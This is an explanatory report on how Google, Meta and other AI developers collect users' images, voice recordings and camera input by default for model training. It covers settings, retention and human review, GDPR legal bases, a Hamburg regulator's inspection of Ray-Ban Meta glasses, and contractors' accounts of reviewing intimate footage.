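# Training AI by Default on Users' Images, Voice Recordings and Camera Input

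## How a photo or voice recording becomes training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI accept photographs, speech, screen captures and live camera video as well as typed text. Engineers call such input multimodal data. The company that runs the assistant has to process a photo or recording to respond to the user. Many companies also keep the material and train AI models on it, which means running it through a model and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that later versions perform better. Training by default means doing this with a person's data unless that person turns it off.

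King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. For Amazon they relied on a notice in the chat interface, because the company's privacy policy did not mention AI training. Chats can include images, files and voice recordings, and several of the six reserve the right to train on those too.

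### Opt-in, opt-out and "default opt-in"

An opt-in system keeps a user's photo out of training until the user ticks a box or turns on a switch. In an opt-out system, the switch is already on, and the user has to find it and turn it off. "Default opt-in" means that the company has enrolled a user who has done nothing, so it is another name for opt-out collection.

Even careful writers confuse "opt-in" with "opt-out". In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users refused. Previously, it had done so only if users agreed. King and colleagues describe this change as a switch to "opt-out by default" in their main text, but as a move from opt-out "to opt-in" in a footnote. It is safest to use "opt-in" only when no training happens until the person actively agrees. For example, Google lets human reviewers analyse image searches for product improvement only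 if the user has chosen to "donate" them.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out determines who has to act. In *Opt-in vs. opt-out approaches to personal information processing*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, writes that opt-in shifts the burden from the consumer to the company. An opt-out control is a setting, form or deletion tool that the company provides so that the consumer can stop a use already under way.

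Some settings take their initial value from a choice the user made years earlier. When Google replaced an older activity setting with a new one for its search services, it turned the new setting on for people who had the old one on, as it explains in *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. The new history may include images and audio. An inherited setting is hard to class as opt-in because the user made the earlier choice for another purpose.

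### From the camera to the answer

In a hypothetical example, Mara photographs a medicine bottle in her kitchen and asks an AI assistant aloud how often she can take the tablets. The photo also shows her son at the edge of the frame and an opened bank letter under the bottle, and the recording picks up her husband talking on the phone behind her.

Mara's request is typical. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) classified 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot. The tasks most often required recognising objects, and reading text in the image came third, just behind general knowledge. About three quarters of the conversations needed several abilities at once. Hers does too, because the model has to read the label and then connect the words to what it has learned about the drug.

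First, the camera records everything in front of the lens, and the phone usually adds metadata to the image file: the time, the phone model and, if location is switched on for the camera, the coordinates of the kitchen. The microphone may have been working before Mara spoke. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes how this works in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). An assistant on standby listens continuously but holds only a few seconds of sound, on the device, and compares them with its wake phrase. The software computes a confidence score for the match and opens a channel to the company's servers if the score passes a threshold. Developers tend to set the threshold low so that the device seldom misses a real command, and then run a stricter check on the server. As a result, the device sends some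 recordings to the server by mistake.

The phone then uploads the photo and the speech. According to the EDPB, most voice processing in 2021 took place on remote servers, although some providers were building systems to do part of it on the device.

On the server, speech software turns Mara's question into text. In a conventional voice assistant, a second program identifies her request and the relevant details, a third retrieves outside information if necessary, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. Newer models process pictures and sound more directly. They cut an image into small patches and a recording into short slices, which are 40 milliseconds long in one version of Gemma, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. They then convert each piece into a list of numbers, the same kind they use for words. This lets the model treat the photo, the question and its own unfinished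 answer as one sequence, which it extends a piece at a time.

None of this changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, so Mara could get her reply from a model that never learns anything from her. The answer requires capture, upload, interpretation, lookup and reply. Along with the bottle, the upload included her son, the bank letter and her husband's voice, though none of these steps needed them.

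### From the answer to the training set

Storing a photo or recording briefly serves the conversation itself. If Mara asks next whether her son could take the same tablets, the assistant needs the earlier exchange. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the storage period is 72 hours for people who have turned the history setting off, partly for this reason and partly for safety and in case of a system failure. Storage for months or years serves other purposes, such as a searchable history, personalisation and training. Simple voice commands can work without any storage after processing. On Meta's older Ray-Ban Stories glasses, users can turn off voice storage and still use the voice controls, and the company then deletes each recording immediately after processing it, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

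Companies still have a reason to want the recordings. Speech varies with accent, dialect, age and room, and a model trained on studio recordings may fail in a noisy kitchen. Meta argues that recordings from people who speak a regional dialect help its products understand others who speak it. The EDPB accepts that the range and quality of the data affect how well an assistant works, but that does not mean the company needs to train on Mara's recording to answer her.

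Before training, a company may de-identify what it has stored by removing account links, names, faces or other identifiers. Google says in *Find & manage Search Services History* that it disconnects data from the user's account before training on it and runs automatic filters for identifying or sensitive information. King and colleagues report that Microsoft told users it tries to strip metadata from images and blur faces. In Mara's photo, blurring would hide her son's face. Cutting the link to her account would leave her name on the pharmacy label and her address on the letter, unless another filter found and removed them.

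Employees or contractors then look at some of the images and listen to some of the recordings, label them, or grade the model's answers. Google's reviewers judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. In an example from the EDPB, a user repeats a command three times because the voice assistant does not understand it. Reviewers correct the three transcripts, and the company adds the recordings and transcripts to its training data. Because failures are useful for training, Mara's photo would be a better candidate for review if the assistant had misread the dose. Reviewers also look for abuse and safety problems, and Google continues this work for people who have turned the history setting off.

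The company then selects which files to use. Developers drop duplicates and poor-quality items, and only a fraction of requests reaches a reviewer. Privacy notices describe only what may happen to a file, so Mara cannot tell from them whether hers went into a training set.

### What training does with an image or a sound

Developers usually train a large model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts a missing or following piece of an enormous collection of material, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct piece more likely. Developers often pair images and sounds with text. Google added captions at several levels of detail to the audio and video for its video model Gemini Omni Flash, according to the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. Training on a captioned photo of a hand holding a medicine bottle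 would strengthen the statistical connection between the words in the caption and the shapes in the photo.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, each pairing a request with a good response. Mara's photo and question, together with a reviewer's corrected answer, would make one example. For a speech recogniser, an example would be her recording paired with an accurate transcript.

In a further stage, people grade the model's answers or choose the better of two, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The photo is part of the prompt, and the training signal comes from people's judgments of the answers.

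Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists material for all of these stages: images, audio and video for pretraining, and instruction examples and human-preference data for the later ones. It also states that Google trains AI models on user chats with Gemini Apps, but doesn't specify at which stage. The omission matters to someone in Mara's position because a picture that a contractor has studied and annotated carries different risks from one that passes once through pretraining among billions of others.

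Suppose Mara deletes the conversation a year later. The company can erase her photo, but this does not change the trained model, which contains weights rather than the photo itself. Training on the photo changed those weights slightly, and these changes are mixed with the changes from every other example. The sure way to remove the photo's influence is to train the model again without it. Deletion therefore mainly limits future use. Meta promises to stop using deleted recordings to improve its products, but King and colleagues point out that a developer may still benefit from data it no longer holds, through models it trained earlier. Some copies may also remain after the user deletes the originals. Google keeps for up to three years chats that reviewers have seen, disconnected from the user's account.

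Most photos probably contribute only slightly to a general pattern the model learns, such as what medicine bottles look like. Sometimes, however, a model retains details specific to one training example. Researchers call this memorization, and it is why a trained model can itself be a privacy risk.

### How images, speech and video differ from typed text

Typed text can be very revealing, since a person who explains a symptom to a chatbot often gives the cause and family history too, but that person typed each word. A camera records whatever is in view, and a user who photographs a bottle may not notice the letter under it until later, or ever. The problem is worst for blind people, who often photograph things to learn what they are. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of how blind and low-vision people manage visual privacy, lists prescriptions, financial documents,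 addresses and faces among the sensitive content of shared pictures.

Such content is also harder to filter. Software can search typed text for anything shaped like a telephone number, but in a photo it must first find the object and identify it. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) tested models on finding private objects that had been marked in 1,028 photos taken by people with visual impairments. The models had the most trouble with objects that were small, inconspicuous or without text, and with recognising that a picture contained nothing private.

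A bystander is someone who is recorded by another person's device and has no account or agreement with the company. Mara's son and husband are bystanders. A typed message can describe other people, but a recording contains their faces and voices. The EDPB advises designers to filter out background voices where they can. Video also captures movement and the layout of a home, and a screen capture may include a friend's message that had just arrived.

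Faces and voices can identify people even when no name is attached. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a recognisable face qualifies without a caption. Biometric data is a narrower category. It covers personal data that come from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour and that allow or confirm unique identification, such as a faceprint. The EDPB calls voice data inherently biometric, but says that a voice recording, like a photograph, falls under the special rules for biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means to identify the speaker. Those rules would therefore apply to building a voiceprint from Mara's question to identify her, but not to simply storing the recording.

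A voice recording also gives clues to things the speaker never said, such as sex, age and stress, and the EDPB notes patented methods for estimating health and emotional state from a voice. A company that holds a voice sample could analyze it in these ways, whether or not it does. Similarly, location metadata in a photo of a bottle can show where the bottle's owner lives.

### The legal terms for each use

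Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for, so the same photo can require more than one. One such basis, performance of a contract, covers what is necessary to deliver the service the user asked for. The EDPB applies it to transcribing and interpreting a voice request but generally not to training, reasoning that an assistant already works when the customer first switches it on.

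The two main legal bases for training are consent and legitimate interests. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, as the IAPP explains in *Yes, how opt-in consent really works*. Legitimate interests requires no agreement, but the company must show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that aim. The person also has a right to object, which lets them demand that the processing stop. A user who has done nothing has not consented, so training by default in Europe rests on legitimate interests.

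In October 2026, Google's legal basis was contract for answering questions in Gemini, legitimate interests for improving its models, and consent for using audio and live recordings to improve its services. If Mara had asked her question in Gemini's live voice mode with the history setting on, Google could have trained on her uploaded photo and the transcript of her words unless she opted out, but on the audio of her voice only if she agreed.

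## What company notices and settings say

Other products, including others from Google, would have applied different training defaults to Mara's photo and spoken question. Companies describe these defaults in privacy notices, help pages and emails to customers, and often revise them. In 2026, both Google and Meta changed their settings for pictures.

### Google Search: from Visual Search History to Save Media

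Until 2026, an account setting called Web & App Activity determined whether Google kept a record of what a signed-in user did in Search, Maps and other services. It included a separate setting for pictures, Visual Search History, which was off by default, according to Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity*. Google Lens, a tool that identifies what is in a photo, still worked with Visual Search History off, but Google saved the picture to the user's account only if the user had turned the setting on. Google could then train its visual recognition models on the picture. Human reviewers needed a further permission, the "donation" of image searches.

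Google announced new settings in late May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026). Search Services History covers what Google saves from Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, and Personalized Recommendations covers how it tailors results. Google saves images, files, audio and video only when Search Services History is on and the Save Media checkbox within it is ticked. The new settings are rolling out gradually, so some people still have the older ones.

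The two new settings start from the user's most recent choices. Google says that someone who had Web & App Activity on but the older personalisation setting off starts with only the history setting on.

*The most dangerous change in Google's privacy policies newly announced* (Weinstein, 2026), a 5 June post to a privacy mailing list, reproduces Google's notice to users. According to the notice, Save Media starts on if Web & App Activity is on. The rule does not mention Visual Search History, the setting that used to govern pictures. Suppose Mara had left Web & App Activity on to keep a record of her typed searches and had never changed the image setting. Google would not have saved a Lens photo of her medicine bottle to her account before the change, but afterwards it would save the photo, with her son and the bank letter in it, and could train on it.

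Weinstein called this a "BIG deal", while Android Authority presented the change as more control for users. 9to5Google's *New Google Search setting saves images and audio you upload* also described it as partly reassuring, because people can now delete saved media without erasing their text history. These views are compatible, since Google added a more precise control but set it to save for anyone who had the older history setting on.

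Besides Lens photos, the history saved under Save Media can include pictures uploaded to AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) or to its virtual try-on tool, and recordings from voice searches, Search Live conversations and speaking practice in Translate. 9to5Google saw the announcement appear during Circle to Search, in which a user draws around something on the phone's screen, and reported that Google stores whatever is visible on the screen as a screenshot. The history can also contain activity from another person who borrowed the device, and offline activity, which the phone sends once it reconnects.

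Users choose how long the history stays in their account, but Google disconnects the data it uses for training from the account and keeps it for up to four years. Users then have no evident way to delete the training copy of a picture, and Google does not promise on its help page that deleting the picture from the account will delete that copy too.

The 2026 change made training on pictures the default for many people but left human review of them for that purpose opt-in. Google says it will ask permission before it shares media with outside reviewers to improve its models. For image searches, people still give that permission through the donation, which Google now ties to Save Media. The promise does not cover typed queries and AI responses, which reviewers may see without permission, or Google's use of reviewers to look for abuse.

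Turning off Search Services History stops Google from saving new activity and training on it, unless the user sends feedback. Google can still use past history until the user deletes it or the automatic deletion date arrives. The setting therefore offers two options, "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity", and only the second deletes pictures already saved. Google also continues to collect data that it does not associate with the account. It does not train generative models on the search history of people with school or university accounts.

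### Gemini Apps: a different split between pictures and sound

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has its own setting, Keep Activity, which is on by default for users aged 18 or over, according to Google. The setting applies to photos that people upload, including those shared from a gallery such as Google Photos, and to screenshots that Gemini takes when it operates other apps on an Android phone. These screenshots can include anything visible in the app. Reviewers may see the photos and screenshots without asking users for separate permission.

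The Keep Activity setting also applies to transcripts from Gemini Live, the spoken mode. A separate checkbox, off by default, covers audio, camera video and shared screens.

Search and Gemini therefore have opposite defaults. When a person asks a question aloud in Search Live, Google may train on the recording because of an inherited setting, but in Gemini Live it doesn't do so until the person agrees. For a photo, reviewers need extra permission in Search but not in Gemini. Someone who knows the rules of one product could easily be wrong about the other.

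If a user turns on the audio checkbox, Google may use recordings already stored in the account as well as future ones, but turning it off affects only future recordings.

When a user turns Keep Activity off, Gemini can no longer work with Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive, Keep, Tasks, Google Photos, Maps, Flights, Hotels, Google Home, YouTube, YouTube Music, Spotify or the textbook service OpenStax. The user also loses Gemini Spark, a trial feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Phone, Messages and basic utilities still work. Some of the lost features plausibly need a stored history, since an assistant that runs scheduled tasks has to remember them. It is less clear why looking up a flight should require a history that Google may also train on. A less disruptive alternative is a temporary chat, which Google does not use for training and which leaves Keep Activity on for everything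 else.

Some processing continues after the user opts out. Besides storing chats for 72 hours, Google still uses reviewers for safety work, and it says no Gemini setting controls its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Sending feedback is the easiest way to trigger an exception by accident. If a user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google collects the report and up to 24 hours of preceding chats, including any files in them. If Mara complained that Gemini had misread the dose on her label, she would therefore submit the photo too. Google may use all this material to develop its models, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

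### Meta's glasses from 2024 to 2026

Ray-Ban Meta glasses contain a camera, microphones and a voice assistant, Meta AI. In early 2024 Meta began to let wearers ask about what was in front of them. At first they had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. Late that year Meta updated the assistant to infer from an ordinary question, such as a request to name a plant, that it needed a picture. This made the glasses easier to use, but it also made unintended photos more likely because a misheard wake phrase could now lead directly to a photo.

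On 1 October 2024, Android Authority's *Meta won't say if Ray-Ban Meta photos are used to train AI* reported that Meta had declined to say whether it trained AI on photos from its glasses. Meta then told TechCrunch that it could train on any image that users in the United States and Canada had the assistant analyse, according to ITdaily's *Meta uses Ray-Ban Meta AI photos to train AI models*. Photos that never went to the assistant fell under a different policy. PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice* reported that Meta also stored voice commands for training, but that users could at that time refuse when they set up the assistant.

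In April 2025, Meta emailed owners of its Ray-Ban glasses to say that it would store voice recordings by default and that they could no longer turn storage off, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). The assistant's access to the camera would also stay on unless the wearer turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase. Meta said the changes made the assistant easier to use and left users in control. The Decoder responded that users' only options were to delete recordings by hand or give up voice control.

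### What Meta keeps of a voice

The glasses' voice notice, in force since July 2025, defines a voice interaction broadly to include commands, anything said after the assistant activates by mistake, and background sound during either. Meta stores recordings and transcripts for up to a year to improve its products. If its systems detect that an activation was accidental, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detection. An accidental recording that the systems miss would fall under the one-year limit. Staff listen to some recordings after Meta changes the pitch of the voice, which makes the speaker harder to recognise by ear but doesn't remove anything the speaker said.

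Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reported in August 2026 that wearers in the European Union can refuse to have their recordings stored. Wearers in the United States can only delete them afterwards, individually or all at once.

Meta's virtual-reality headset, the Quest, has the same assistant, but its users can choose whether to store their voice recordings, according to a notice effective from October 2025 (Meta, 2025). If they refuse, Meta deletes each recording after processing and the assistant still works, as on the older Ray-Ban Stories. Transcript storage remains on by default. Meta gives its reason about accents and dialects in both notices, but does not explain why storing recordings is optional on the headset and compulsory on the glasses.

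### What Meta keeps of a picture

Meta (2026) wrote in a July 2026 set of answers to common questions that "you, and only you" can see the photos and videos taken with the glasses, unless you choose to share them. It listed using Meta AI as one way of sharing, along with posting on social media. By this definition, a wearer who asks Meta AI what a sign means has shared a photo, though that would not count as sharing in ordinary speech. This meaning of "share" makes Meta's statements about gallery photos consistent with those about training.

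Gallery photos seem to have firmer protection. Meta told Engadget that it does not train on them, even when the owner turns on cloud media, an optional service that stores them on Meta's servers for 30 days. Pictures that the assistant takes to answer a question never appear in the gallery. In August 2026 Meta stored these pictures, and contractors reviewed and labelled some of them to train its models. The wearer had no setting to prevent this.

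Meta introduced an opt-out setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", the next month. Bell (2026) wrote in the headline of *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, an Engadget article of 24 September, that the change applies "if you opt out". When the setting is off, Meta does not store the assistant's pictures, show them to reviewers or train on them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), which summarised Meta's help page. The wearer might lose little beyond some visual reminders.

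The evidence that the setting is on by default is good but indirect. Bell's headline calls it an opt-out, and Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, told owners on 6 November to turn it off. The News International adds that people may be shown the choice when they first set up the glasses or in a notification from the app. A screen that asks new owners to choose would be better than a switch buried in a menu, but it would still be an opt-out if "store" were already selected.

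The setting does not cover voice interactions, things people send to Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram, or metadata, which Meta defines to include text descriptions that its AI writes about a picture. If Mara's glasses had photographed the medicine bottle with the setting off, Meta would discard the image but could retain a sentence about it, and a detailed enough sentence might name the drug. The change also does not apply to pictures Meta processed earlier, so someone who had used the glasses since 2024 could have more than two years of unprotected images.

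### The Facebook camera roll

In October 2025, Meta introduced a Facebook feature in the United States and Canada that suggests collages or edits using photos on a user's phone, including ones the user hasn't shared. With the user's permission, Facebook continually selects pictures from the phone's camera roll and uploads them to Meta's servers.

Users opt in to the upload and the suggestions. Meta said it would not train its AI on these pictures unless the user edited them with its AI tools or shared them. Under these terms, a person who accepts a suggested edit of a birthday photo also makes the photo available for training. As with the glasses, the user gives Meta training data by using an AI feature rather than by answering a question about training.

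The table sets out the Google and Meta settings together.

| Product and data | Source and date | Starting position | Human review | Retention | What turning it off leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search: images, files, audio, video | Google, mid-2026 | On if Web & App Activity was on | For model improvement, only with permission | Training copies up to 4 years | Past history until deletion; feedback |
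| Gemini Apps: chats and uploads | Google, August 2026 | On for adults | Yes, for a subset | 18 months in the account unless changed; reviewed chats up to 3 years | 72-hour storage, safety review, feedback, anonymised data |
| Gemini Apps: audio, Live video, shared screens | Google, August 2026 | Off | Some, if the user turns it on | 18 months in the account unless changed | Transcripts; use for answering and safety |
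| Meta glasses: voice | Meta, July 2025 | On | Yes, with altered pitch | Up to 1 year; accidental recordings 90 days from detection | No off switch in the US |
| Meta glasses: pictures taken by the assistant | The News International, September 2026 | On, according to press reports | Yes, while on | No storage when off | Voice, metadata, earlier pictures, material sent through other apps |
| Meta Quest: voice recordings | Meta, October 2025 | User's choice | Only of stored recordings | Up to 1 year if stored | Transcripts; earlier recordings |

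### Amazon, Apple and the chatbot developers

Amazon once let owners of certain Echo speakers in the United States have the device turn their speech into text and send only the text to Amazon. In March 2025 the company emailed them to say that this option would end on 28 March, and that every request to Alexa, its assistant, would then go to its servers as audio. It said it was making the change because new generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. Amazon moved these owners to a setting under which it deletes recordings after processing them. Deletion also affected Alexa's ability to recognise who is speaking, which depends on saved recordings.

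Apple, by contrast, made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after *The Guardian* reported in 2019 that contractors were hearing private conversations, as UploadVR recounts. In January 2025 the company said that it keeps no audio of Siri requests unless the user has agreed to help improve the assistant.

OpenAI treats images and audio differently, much as Gemini does. In 2025 its setting "Improve the model for everyone" was on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and covered chats, including uploaded images and transcripts of spoken conversations. OpenAI did not train on audio or video clips unless the user chose to share them. Here too, rating an answer could allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user had opted out.

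When Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025, it showed existing users of its chatbot Claude a notice with the training switch already on. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. Even then, it may train its safety systems on chats that those systems flag.

In 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot users separate switches for training on text and on voice. In July 2024 users of the social network X discovered a setting, already on, that allowed xAI to train on their public posts and their conversations with Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X.

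### A comparison of six developers

King and colleagues at Stanford made the most systematic comparison of these documents. They used the definitions in the California Consumer Privacy Act to draw up questions about what each developer collects, what it trains on, how long it keeps the data and what choices users have. They then applied the same questions to all six companies' documents. This makes the answers comparable even where companies use different words, and shows where answers are missing.

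They found that all six developers appear to train by default and that some keep chats indefinitely. Four of the six appear to train on children's chats and to combine chats with data about the same customers from their other products. They also found that developers may train on sensitive details disclosed in conversation, such as health information and biometric data. The policies did not give enough information to settle many points.

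The study's repeated "appear" is appropriate because researchers can establish from a policy what a company has reserved the right to do, but have to infer what it does when the text is vague. If a policy doesn't mention a practice, the company may not engage in it or may not have disclosed it. The study covers chatbots and dates from 2025, before Save Media and the new setting on Meta's glasses. It also leaves out xAI.

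### Why the companies want the material

Some of the reasons companies give for collecting this material are strong. Meta uses reviewers to find commands that machines are likely to misinterpret, and no company can find those without hearing what the person said. Google uses accidental activations to train Gemini not to switch on by mistake, which protects the privacy of people it would otherwise record. Google also cites improving accuracy, detecting abuse and updating the filters that block harmful requests, all of which are easier with examples of real use.

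The same reasons do not settle whether users should have to opt in or opt out. A developer that wants to understand regional accents needs many speakers with those accents, but it does not need every customer. On the Quest, Meta uses its argument about regional dialects to ask for volunteers. A company could answer that volunteers would be too few or too similar to cover all the ways people talk. That may be right, but Meta and Google give no figures in these notices for how many recordings they need or how much worse their products would be without the default.

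Safety is a better argument for brief storage and targeted review than for general training. Google already separates safety work from training, since it continues its safety work on the chats of people who have opted out.

### What documents cannot prove

A privacy notice sets a limit on what a company allows itself to do with users' data. None of the notices for Search, Gemini or the glasses gives the number of pictures used for training or the share that reviewers opened. An outsider therefore cannot tell from them whether a company trains on nearly everything it has reserved the right to use or only on a small sample.

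Company statements deserve different amounts of trust. Meta has little reason to invent its admission that contractors look at pictures from its glasses, but its assurances are harder to rely on. *Bystander Privacy* (2025), Meta's paper about people who come into view of the glasses, says the company will take steps "like removing key identifiable information" when the assistant uses the camera. The paper does not define "key", list the other steps or give an error rate. Contractors have disputed how well the filtering works.

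A company's statements can also contradict each other. A small white light on the front of the glasses shows people nearby when the camera is in use. After Swedish newspapers reported on the contractors, Meta responded that the light always comes on when the glasses capture images, according to UploadVR, which added that this was true. But in its July 2025 paper, Meta had written that the light would stay off while the assistant used the camera, except on the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A person facing a newer pair cannot tell from these statements whether the camera is idle when the light is off. To find out, someone has to put on the glasses, ask the assistant a question and watch the light.

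## What device inspections and reviewers' accounts reveal

The Hamburg data protection authority, which supervises Meta and Google in Germany, checked the light on both generations of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, an article by Nicolaus (2026) for the German newsroom Correctiv, reports that when a wearer asks about the surroundings, the light glows weakly on the first generation and stays off on the second. So Meta's 2025 paper was right about the newer glasses, and the company's later assurance that the light always comes on was wrong.

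The light was a small part of a longer investigation. The authority (HmbBfDI) had already given the glasses a chapter in its annual report for 2025. In September 2026 it published a full examination of the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, released in 2023. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, reported for the news site netzpolitik.org that specialists in social networks, technical data protection and AI law worked on it together.

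### Inside the glasses and the app

Rijo (2026), in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, reports that investigators took the frame apart and found a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, a Qualcomm processor and 32 gigabytes of flash memory. They could not copy the memory because the chip had no accessible contact points and standard adapters did not work on it. A copy might have shown what the glasses keep after they send a picture to the phone, and whether deleted recordings are actually erased.

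The Hamburg investigators then installed the companion app, which connects the glasses to Meta's servers, on a Google Pixel 7 and monitored its traffic. To read encrypted traffic, a tester usually places a computer between the phone and the server and makes the phone trust that computer as if it were the server. Developers can design an app to refuse such a connection. Most of the traffic in the Hamburg test stayed unreadable, but the investigators could decrypt one path, which the app used for diagnostic reports. Every time it synced, the app sent Meta the phone's model, the versions of its operating system and kernel (the system's core), and an identifier that stays the same over time. Meta could use these details to recognise the device again, but they don't show what happens to pictures or speech.

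Full decryption would have shown a tester that Meta received a picture, but not whether Meta deleted it a second later, showed it to a contractor or trained on it. If Mara asks the glasses about her medicine bottle, the picture has to reach a server for her to get an answer, whatever Meta does with it afterward. Deletion, review and training all happen on Meta's own computers, which an inspection of the device cannot examine.

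An access request can reveal more. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the investigators did this through Meta's Account Center to learn what the company logs. But the company compiles the reply, so outsiders have trouble noticing omissions. Requests also work best for customers. Mara's husband, whose voice is in the background of her recording, may not have an account he can use to file one.

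The investigators also found a log of the assistant's activity. It recorded each voice command, the time, and the assistant's state (listening, processing, finished, then inactive). One field held the text that the assistant read aloud to the wearer. Even without images or audio, someone reading Mara's log would learn when she asked her question and what dose the assistant told her to take, and might well learn the name of the drug.

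### How often the glasses listen by mistake

The authority also tested the wake phrases, "Hey Meta" and "OK Meta". They started a recording almost exclusively when the wearer said them, which the investigators attributed to the directional arrangement of the microphones. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words, such as "metamorphosis". The software generally detected the mistake and stopped recording.

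This result favours Meta and seems to conflict with UploadVR's explanation that intimate pictures reached contractors because the glasses often misheard the wake phrase. Both can be true, because even a rare error happens many times when many people use a product. To take invented figures, if a million wearers each set off the assistant by accident once a year and the software caught nine in ten of these mistakes, Meta would still receive 100,000 unintended recordings a year. A good laboratory result therefore does not make the contractors' reports implausible.

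The laboratory result applies only to one model with one version of the software, and Nicolaus criticises the authority for leaving parts of its method unclear, such as the distances and angles from which it judged the light. A test of the wake phrase would also miss other causes of accidental recording. In Live AI, a mode available in the United States and Canada, the glasses can capture video while the wearer holds a continuous conversation with the assistant. Someone who activates the assistant correctly but forgets to end the conversation could record a great deal.

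### Empty tables for faces

Most unexpectedly, a database that the app keeps on the phone contained tables called "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group". The names suggest software that finds faces in pictures, groups those that seem to belong to the same person and sets aside doubtful matches. All the tables were empty. The authority concluded that the basic structure for face recognition was in place and that Meta could activate such a feature later, but it found no proof that the feature was running.

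Table names are weak evidence of purpose. A developer might prepare the same tables for a photo album that groups pictures by face, as albums on many phones do, without identifying anyone to a stranger. Other evidence makes a more ambitious plan more likely. Mehrotra and Cameron (2026), in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta’s smart glasses contain code*, had reported in WIRED three months earlier that Meta had silently added face-recognition code to its glasses software. The code belonged to a feature called NameTag. IBTimes UK's *New Meta Glasses Pitch an 'Enhanced Privacy Platform'* (2026) reported that the code was dormant but had already reached millions of phones. The article added that questions about faceprints, storage and consent remained unanswered while Meta was planning a more private way to process AI requests from its glasses.

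Two separate inspections found preparations for face recognition that ordinary users could not have noticed. Neither found Meta recognising anyone, and recognising a face is different from training a model on it. HmbBfDI concluded that Meta generally lacks a legal basis for training on data that includes bystanders' faces or voices, but this was a legal judgment rather than something its engineers had observed.

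### The annotators in Nairobi

The public learned how Meta handles pictures after receiving them mainly from the people it paid to look at them. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, working with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published an investigation of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. They had interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels. Several worked on images, video or speech for Meta's AI systems, but some had worked on projects other than the glasses, so the total does not show how many had handled footage from the glasses.

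The workers were data annotators, who label material so that a model can learn from it. They drew boxes around objects in pictures, for example, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. A box marked "bottle" shows a model which part of the picture the word refers to. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that annotators also checked transcripts of conversations with the assistant. UploadVR reports that contractors rated whether the assistant's answers were accurate and useful.

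Reviewers saw people using the toilet, undressing, having sex and watching pornography, as well as bank cards and financial documents. One worker told *Svenska Dagbladet* that the footage ranged "from living rooms to naked bodies" (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). Another said of the people filmed, "I don’t think they know, because if they knew they wouldn’t be recording."

That last remark is an inference, since an annotator sees a clip but not the decision that led to it. The inference is reasonable in many cases and hard to doubt in at least one. Fortune (2026) recounted in March that glasses left on a bedside table had recorded the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it. Fortune described such footage as coming from users who opt in to sharing data for training, but at the time, wearers who asked the assistant about a picture could not refuse review.

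### Filtering and Meta's reply

Meta replied that when people share content with Meta AI, it sometimes uses contractors to review this material to improve the glasses, as its privacy policy says. It said it first filters the data to protect privacy, for instance by blurring faces and number plates. Its terms warn users that review of their interactions "may be automated or manual (human)", according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

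The annotators said that the face-blurring filter sometimes failed and left people identifiable. They also described a problem that better blurring would not solve. Even with every face hidden, an image can still show a naked body, a bedroom or a bank card. The person shown might object just as strongly to being watched by a stranger in Nairobi, even if the stranger could not name them.

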